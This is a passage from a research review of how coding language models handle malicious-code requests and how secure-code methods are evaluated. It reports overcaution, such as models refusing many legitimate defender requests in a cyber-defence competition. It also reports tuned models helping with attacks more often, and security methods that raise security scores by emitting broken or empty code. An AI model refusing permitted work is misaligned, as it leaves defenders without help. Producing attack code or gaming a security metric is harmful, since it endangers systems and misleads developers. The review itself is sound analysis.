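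ProSec's drop on the MITRE test, from 99.1% to 82.5%, is much harder to dismiss. About 175 of the tuned model's 1,000 answers helped with an attack, compared with 9 from the original model, even though the tuned model wrote more secure code on all three tests of vulnerable code. Each of ProSec's preference pairs rewards one program over another, so the training never rewards a refusal. This may simply make a model more likely to write code, whatever the request.

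## How often do models refuse malicious requests, and legitimate ones?

Refusal rates depend heavily on which requests researchers choose. On RMCBench, a collection of requests for malicious code, eleven models refused an average of 29%. On MalwareBench, another such collection, the average was about 61% for requests in their original wording. Young and Moody (2026) cite both figures in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. The two tests used different prompts and different models, so the gap is weak evidence about whether one group of models is safer.

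*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review by the same two researchers, compares 13 collections of this kind, which range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and have no common list of malware types. None included a standard statistic for how consistently its judges labelled the models' answers as refusals.

The results below concern requests for malicious code or other help with attacks, and legitimate requests that resemble them. None of the results measures whether models write vulnerable code.

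### Code and knowledge

Coding models refuse requests for harmful explanations more often than matching requests for code. In the review's own unpublished test of 13 models, the gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

A gap of that size can make a combined refusal rate almost meaningless. Suppose a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests. Its combined rate would be 84% on a collection where 80% of the prompts ask for knowledge and the rest ask for code, but 51% if those proportions were reversed.

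Young and Moody separate requests for code from requests for knowledge in both of their collections. The first has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge, and the larger one has 4,748 and 1,923. Each of the five judging models was given a prompt with instructions and eight worked examples, and replied with a single word, "code" or "knowledge". Only four of the 6,675 prompts in the larger collection did not get a majority label.

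At least four judges agreed on 95.0% of these prompts, and all five agreed on 76.9%. Judges would sometimes agree by chance, so Young and Moody also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of judges that agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the larger collection, about 90% of pairs agreed. Since roughly 70% of the labels were "code", about 59% of pairs would agree by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.767. The first collection had a kappa of 0.876.

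Kappa is misleading when almost every prompt has the same label. All 320 prompts from MalwareBench received the label "code", and 98.9% of pairs agreed. Kappa was still slightly below zero, because the agreement expected by chance was about as high. Young and Moody rely on the plain agreement rate for MalwareBench and three similar sources.

The judges for the two collections gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts that both groups judged. Young and Moody present this as strong evidence that the distinction does not depend on the choice of judges. However, they list Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next in both groups, despite writing that the groups had no judge in common, so the agreement, though high, is not quite as independent as they suggest. No people checked the labels, so a mistake that all the models tend to make would go unnoticed.

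Even with the knowledge prompts separated out, the code prompts differ from one another. By Young and Moody's classification, only 756 of the 4,748 code prompts come from sources of direct requests for something harmful. Most of the others disguise the request in some way. Another 971 look like ordinary requests from developers, and the danger is that a model will include a scam web address in its code. The best answer to these is working code without the scam address, and a refusal would not help an honest developer. A single refusal rate for all 4,748 prompts would therefore again combine prompts that call for different responses. Young and Moody left testing models on the larger collection to separate work.

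### Are coding models safer than general ones?

*Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 models on 509 handwritten prompts about harmful uses of software. Only 155 concern malware, and the rest cover copyright infringement and other unfair or dangerous uses, such as biased code.

The researchers sorted the responses into four types: a refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, and a direct answer. Three of them labelled 1,000 responses by hand, with an agreement score of 0.95 out of 1. The team then used these labels to train a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier agreed with the human labels fairly well, at 0.82 to 0.85, but less closely than the researchers agreed with one another.

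When asked for malware, models most often refused or answered with a warning. They answered directly 10% to 20% of the time for most types of malware.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked the 70 models by how many of the 509 prompts they answered directly, with the fewest direct answers ranked first. The three coding models came 20th, 49th and 62nd. The ranking also includes general models from the same developers, so the two types can be compared.

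| Developer | Coding model | General models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20th | 18th |
| Google (PaLM 2 family) | 49th | 56th and 70th |
| Mistral AI | 62nd | 23rd to 55th |

Google's coding model did better than its general counterparts, Mistral's did worse than all of its general counterparts, and DeepSeek's coding and general models did almost the same. Three models are weak evidence about coding models as a group, but these results give no reason to think that coding models are safer than general ones. Mistral's coding model is Codestral-Mamba, which researchers could not make refuse by steering its activations.

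Later training seemed to matter more than whether a model specialised in code. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B came 32nd, while Hermes 2 Pro, another developer's version of the same model, came 66th. Larger models tended to give fewer direct answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27).

The ranking counts only direct answers, which is a drawback for judging malicious code. A model that supplies a harmful program with a warning ranks above one that gives no warning, although the program would do the same damage. This might explain why a version of Dolphin, the "uncensored" model that often complied even with SafeDecoding, came eighth. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also left out models above a certain price, so the list lacks some of the most capable models of the time.

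### Results for newer models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them on malicious, harmless and dual-use tasks. A dual-use task is one that could serve either attack or defence. *Claude Code*, an online summary of the company's results, gives these figures for two models working in its coding agent of the same name:

| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Dual-use and harmless tasks completed |
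|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.7% | 92.8% |

Mythos Preview refused many more of the malicious tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer of the legitimate ones. Some of the uncompleted tasks may have been ordinary failures rather than refusals. The conditions also differed slightly, since only Sonnet 4.6 received an extra reminder.

Which model is preferable depends partly on how many tasks are malicious. If one task in 100 is malicious, Mythos Preview would refuse it almost every time and fail on about seven of the 99 legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.6 would accept the malicious task about one time in five but fail on only two or three legitimate ones.

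Anthropic found the same trade-off between Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, while continuing to help with dual-use and harmless security work.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of safety tuning because successive models also differ in many other ways. Isolating it would require testing the same model before and after tuning. The PurpCode experiments did this, but their test of requests for help with cyberattacks was saturated and had no separate count for malicious code.

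### Refusals during a defence exercise

People who defend computer systems often need to examine malware or reproduce an attack, so their questions can resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned exercise.

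The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
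| Reading logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. They also counted deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that lacked practical detail. The share of requests that the models refused outright must therefore be lower than 12.2%, though a defender under attack may find a vague answer as useless as a refusal.

Developers' own tests can give far lower rates. According to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These refusals were concentrated in areas including cybersecurity, and an average over many subjects can be very low even if people in one profession meet refusals regularly. Opus 4.5 is also newer than the models in the competition, and the two tests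 used different prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects progress.

A safer model does not have to refuse more legitimate requests. SafeDecoding greatly increased such refusals in some tests, but PurpCode's training reduced them.

### Does refusal follow vocabulary or intent?

Campbell and colleagues argue that models react to the language of a request more than to its purpose. Attackers and defenders both use words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained such words and 11.2% of the others.

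The models also refused more often when users said they were defenders or had permission, rejecting 21.8% of these prompts compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may signal a sensitive request, or that the models may have learned to associate it with attackers, who make the same claim. The refusal rate reached 50% when a prompt contained both a marked word and a statement of permission, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

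The figure of 2.72 may not reflect wording alone. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real prompts by keyword and did not write matched pairs, so a prompt containing "exploit" may also have asked for something riskier. The marked words may make a refusal more likely, but they can't explain most of the refusals in this study. The percentages imply that these words appeared in only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts, and that about 255 of the 291 refusals were responses to prompts without them.

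Campbell and colleagues' own further analysis supports a broader explanation. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the marked words and statements of permission scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meaning of a whole prompt, scored 0.827.

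Refused prompts also tended to be similar in meaning. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. The models seem to refuse requests related to harmful subjects, whether or not the requests contain a suspicious word.

The study shows that a legitimate purpose often fails to prevent a refusal. It still doesn't directly test whether models take intent into account, because every user was a legitimate defender and there were no attackers' requests to compare.

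Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorisation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) at the security company Irregular doubt that this can work from the request alone, because users can hide their intent and a model cannot reliably deduce it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they also found that three leading models treated two requests for identical actions differently because of the introductory text. They think a refusal policy should ignore the stated purpose and consider what the answer would enable someone to do.

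Their framework rates a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out,
- how much harm that attack could do,
- how much expertise the answer would supply,
- how much it could help a defender,
- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

For example, checking a company's source code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws in the same code contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to work out how to exploit them. Writing a program that exploits the flaws contributes meaningfully, and also finding targets and attacking them would complete most of the attack. The user's explanation does not affect any of these ratings.

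In their framework, Linder and colleagues also assess the harm a single answer could do, because a few capable attackers cause much of the damage, but they assess the benefit across all users, because defensive work consists of many ordinary requests. This could favour answering a common request even if an attacker might occasionally gain something from it.

The scheme still takes some account of intent. Linder and colleagues treat an unusual request as a possible sign of a malicious user, which could count against a defender with an unusual problem. The ratings also depend on expert judgement, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The framework can therefore make a policy more consistent, but two organisations using it could still refuse different requests. Linder and colleagues say that developers also need controls that assess a user's requests together, because the framework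 rates only one request at a time.

### Partial help and vetted access

Instead of fully answering or refusing a request, a model can decline the harmful part and offer safe information, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted as a separate type of response. Developers can also decide which kinds of security work to allow for everyone. For instance, all users can search source code for vulnerabilities with Claude Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block some other security tasks.

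Another option is to pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The user still gets a reply, but without the newer model's stronger hacking abilities. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken interventions, so it is not an over-refusal rate.

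Anthropic also offers different levels of access to the same model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic checks who these users are before the conversation starts, so the model does not have to infer intent from a prompt alone.

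False alarms mostly affect people without this access. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that Fable 5.1's safeguards would still block some harmless and borderline requests. They wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but the company kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Vetting is also of little use to defenders who have not applied for access before they need help during an attack.

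## Do the gains remain when security and function are tested together?

Some gains remain, but they are usually much smaller than the gains in the security rate alone. A method can raise the security rate, but not the joint score for security and function, by making a model write less working code, because a program that does nothing has no security flaws to find. All the results in this section concern vulnerable code.

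### How a security rate can mislead

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. A checker finds no flaw in 70 of them, 40 work, and 30 do both.

| | No flaw found | Flaw found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not work | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The security rate is 70%, but the joint score is only 30%, because 40 of the 70 "secure" programs don't work.

Now suppose that security training makes the model write an empty function in place of each of the ten working programs with a flaw. The security rate rises to 80%, and the share of working programs that are secure, another common measure, rises from 75% to 100%. The model writes ten fewer dangerous programs, but the joint score is still 30%, so the developer has no more usable programs than before.

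Reporting the security rate next to pass@1 does not show how many programs are both secure and correct. If 70 of 100 programs have no detected flaw and 40 work, anywhere from 10 to 40 could meet both conditions. Many researchers also measure security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, such as HumanEval, so they cannot tell how many programs would pass both tests.

Another weakness of SVEN's version of the security rate is that it leaves out duplicates and programs that do not compile. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once. Its security rate would be 50%, although only one suggestion in ten is secure. Sun and colleagues still used this definition in August 2026, alongside separate tests of correctness. Other recent work has moved to measuring security and correctness jointly, which *SEEK* (2026) describes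 as standard.

### SVEN's gain under the joint score

Fu and colleagues re-evaluated SVEN on their CodeGuard+ benchmark, using CodeGen-2.7B and ordinary nucleus sampling.

| Measure | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 |
| pass@1 | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 |
| Working programs that are secure | 40.86% | 51.80% | +10.94 |
| Joint score | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 |

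SVEN made the working programs more secure, but the model wrote fewer working programs, which cancelled most of the benefit. With beam sampling, the gain was 2.53 points when security and function were tested together.

Some prompts had large losses that the averages don't show. Of the 33 prompts that covered flaw types from SVEN's training data, 11 had a lower joint score with SVEN even though their security rate was the same or higher. One of these was for a web page that greets a visitor by name. SVEN raised the security rate on this prompt from 22.8% to 100% but lowered the joint score from 18% to 4%.

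The joint score fell most, by 74%, on the task of deleting an e-mail address from a database. In one answer, the model passed the address separately from the command, as a secure query should, but the command was only `SELECT?`, which neither looked up the address nor deleted it. When asked in a different prompt for code to check whether a web address responds, the model wrote only comments.

### Three methods under one protocol

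In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and a third method, PromSec, in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* PromSec changes the prompt rather than the model or its decoding. It scans a program for flaws, repairs them with a separate neural network, and has a language model write a new prompt based on the repaired program. It repeats these steps until it finds no flaws or reaches a limit.

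SVEN and SafeCoder made ten attempts at completing each of 67 incomplete Python programs from CodeSecEval, a dataset that supplies executable tests for both function and security. Tessa and colleagues checked the results with those tests, two static analysers (CodeQL and Bandit), and GPT-4o as a judge.

| Method | CodeQL: secure | Bandit: secure | GPT-4o: secure | Tests: secure and functional | Non-functional |
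|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL rated 64.8% of SafeCoder's outputs secure, but only 3.0% were both secure and functional. SafeCoder produced no program in about 27% of attempts. These count as failures, but excluding them would raise the 3.0% only to about 4%.

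One of PromSec's programs had to read data from a web request but crashed because it treated the request as the wrong type of object, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another case, the model wrote sound code for creating an encryption key but left out the function the task required, so the tests had nothing to call. A developer could fix that in a minute, so a program that fails the joint test can still be useful.

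The comparison includes no untuned models, so these figures show how few programs were usable but not whether the methods helped. Tessa and colleagues also report a count that should be stricter, in which all three checkers and the tests had to approve a program. This gives 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, all higher than the figures for the tests alone. A program that passes every check must also have passed the tests, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. Either way, the joint rates are far below CodeQL's.

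Slight changes to the prompts also lowered the security rate, by up to 13 percentage points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder.

### Are the models too old, or the tasks too hard?

SVEN ran on CodeGen models, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5. These models are all old, and most are small. We can see how much this matters by looking at newer models that had no security training.

Lunghi and colleagues tested three of them on SecEvalPlus, another part of CodeSecEval. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had a joint score of 9.3%, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had 31.4%. Most of their programs passed the functional tests (73% and 83%), but far fewer passed the security tests (10% and 33%). The choice of model clearly matters, but the tasks are also hard because their security tests are demanding.

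The next table compares these scores with results on other tasks. The CodeGuard+ figures come from *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026). They wrote new tests for 11 of the CodeGuard+ tasks and used a slightly older DeepSeek model, V4-Flash.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench: 84 web server applications | 4.8% | 38.9% |
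| SecEvalPlus: 140 short programs | 9.3% | 31.4% |
| RiskyPy: 73 tasks that tend to trigger analyser warnings | 31.5% | 52.5% |
| CodeGuard+: 11 tasks | 76.4% | 89.1% |

The same Qwen model scores anywhere from 5% to 76% depending on the test, so a low joint score is of little use for judging a security method without the untuned model's score on the same test. Larger models can score low too. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real software projects, GPT-4.1 had a joint score of 6.7% and DeepSeek-V3 4.8%.

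A better model does not necessarily gain more from SVEN. Fu and colleagues measured a joint score of 51.1% for CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN on CodeGuard+ tasks for flaw types in SVEN's training data. On such tasks, Huang and colleagues measured 70.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with SVEN, but 69.6% without it, so the gain was less than one point.

### Gains that disappear

Dai and colleagues did compare each method with the original model, testing SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and constrained decoding on BigCodeBench and an extended version of SecCodePLT. Constrained decoding had the mixed results described earlier, and none of the other three raised the joint score on BigCodeBench.

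With GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench, PromSec's security gain disappeared when function was also tested. The security rate according to Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, but pass@1 fell from 51% to 32%, and the joint score fell from 32% to 24%.

The methods often broke programs that the models had originally written correctly and securely. Between 9% and 84% of these programs stopped working, depending on the model and method. With SVEN, 59% of DeepSeek-Coder's stopped working.

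Methods other than constrained decoding also removed flaws by deleting the code around them. Some of DeepSeek-Coder's working but flawed programs became "secure" but stopped working. The share of these with deleted code ranged from 60% with SafeCoder to 92% with PromSec. Some of the other outputs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

Security methods can also introduce flaws. On the extended SecCodePLT tasks, about 7% of the programs that had been secure became insecure. In an example from BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder originally wrote code that safely copied a spreadsheet with a Python library. Under constrained decoding, it wrote code that put the user's file names into a system command, which would let an attacker add their own commands.

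A joint score gives no credit to a secure program that passes nine tests out of ten, though a developer might finish it easily. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient measure, SAFE, which gives each secure program a score based on the share *p* of functional tests that it passes:

$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

A secure program that passes 90% of its tests scores 0.85, one that passes half scores 0.38, and any insecure program scores zero. Most methods also failed to improve this score. With PromSec, GPT-3.5's average on BigCodeBench fell from 0.44 to 0.38, so programs that failed only a few tests do not fully explain the loss of function.

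### Why checkers disagree

The joint score still depends on what counts as secure. Dai and colleagues ran three static analysers on the same programs, written by Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Bearer alone reported 200 uses of weak or broken cryptography.

They then examined a sample of programs by hand. Of the 42 in their table of results, half were vulnerable.

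| Checker | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | False alarms (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL was right whenever it reported a flaw, but it missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama found them all only because it labeled every program vulnerable. Neither kind of checker was reliable by itself, though the sample is small and comes from one model with SVEN.

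Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) explain one such disagreement in *Position*. A program written with SVEN takes a login token from a web request and unpacks it with Python's `pickle`, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL did not. CodeQL traces untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, and here its trace stopped inside a block of error-handling code.

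Combining analysers helps only if at least one of them can detect the flaw, and some flaws match no pattern. If a program lets any user read any other user's invoices, each line may look normal, and the flaw is a missing permission check. To detect it, an analyser would need information about which users are allowed to see which invoices.

Warnings can also be uninformative where they are common. Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings with the results of real attacks on the web applications in BaxBench. Among DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working applications, 39% of those that received a warning could be exploited, compared with 41% overall.

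Human judgement doesn't settle every case either. Two software engineering experts labelled 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on only 33, mainly because one was much stricter than the other.

### What executed tests add

Security tests that run the program, like those in CWEval, check what it does rather than how its code looks. In the database example, an analyser would look for code that pastes an e-mail address into a command, while a test would submit an address containing SQL and check whether other people's records were still intact. The test can catch a flaw written in an unfamiliar way, but only if someone has thought of the right attack.

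Security tests that run the code still need to be paired with functional tests. When Lunghi and colleagues used analyser warnings to guide DeepSeek on BaxBench, the share of applications that attacks could exploit fell from 32% to 22%. But the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%, because many servers no longer accepted outside connections, which blocked legitimate users as well as attacks. The joint score fell from 39% to 29%.

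In August 2026, Liang and colleagues studied what happens when the model itself can use security tests. They tried five models on 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, the model could see some of the tests, while the rest stayed hidden and covered different behaviour or methods of attack. They calculated the joint score from the hidden tests only.

Showing the model the visible tests before it wrote any code raised the joint score by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The score rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other two. For example, Qwen3-32B's score on CWEval tasks rose from 22% to 73%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on CodeGuard+ tasks fell from 89% to 82%. A simple reminder about security was less reliable. On the CWEval tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score from 29% to 44% but halved Qwen3-32B's, from 22% to 11%.

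Liang and colleagues also used the tests to repair finished programs. The software ran the model's first attempt against the visible tests, reported up to two failures to the model and asked for a new version up to twice. Of 465 first attempts, 252 failed a visible test and went back for revision. The revisions turned 80 failures into programs that passed all the hidden tests, and no program that had been both correct and secure got worse. Returning the full error messages gave almost the same result, with 83 repairs and three programs made worse. Every revision started from the same first attempt, so chance differences between first attempts cannot explain the repairs.

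Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one, and the rate was highest when the model had seen the tests in advance. More rounds of repair would not help these programs, because there is no visible failure to report. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 31 tasks. Developers would also have to write the tests, so they would need to know what kind of attack to expect, much as they would when writing rules for constrained decoding.

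### Methods that raise the joint score

Several methods from earlier sections do better than SVEN on the joint score. Constrained decoding raised it on CodeGuard+. CoGate and SecCodePRM raised it on CWEval, and PurpCode did so by a small margin. DuoSteer improved a looser combined measure for most of the flaws it targeted, and DeepGuard beat SVEN by ten points on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

*SecPI* (2026) tunes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to consider security without a reminder in the prompt. The tuned models did better on CWEval and BaxBench, and their performance on unrelated programming tasks stayed fairly stable. They also had higher joint scores for security and function than PurpCode models built on the same base.

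Current models' code can still become less functional when a method is meant to make it more secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested several methods on all 119 CWEval tasks, with models including Claude Sonnet 5.5. One method, CodeGuarder, lowered Sonnet's pass@1 by 14.1% and its joint score by 14.3%. Adding retrieved security material to the prompt made Sonnet's programs more secure and more correct, but made the open models' programs less correct. The paper's own method, SecGent, had the highest joint score for all five models. Its average joint score on the open models was 15.5% higher, in relative terms, than retrieval's.

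Lunghi and colleagues' guided generation also raised the joint score of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, but much of that gain does not depend on the analyser's warnings. When the model criticised and revised its own code without an analyser, it scored 63.5%, one point less than with guidance, but used about ten times as many tokens.

The two Qwen2.5 models in the same study did not gain significantly from any method, apparently because they could not carry out the harder repairs. One common warning concerned `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 21 of the 33 cases where it received this warning, and it broke no programs that had worked before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 working programs.
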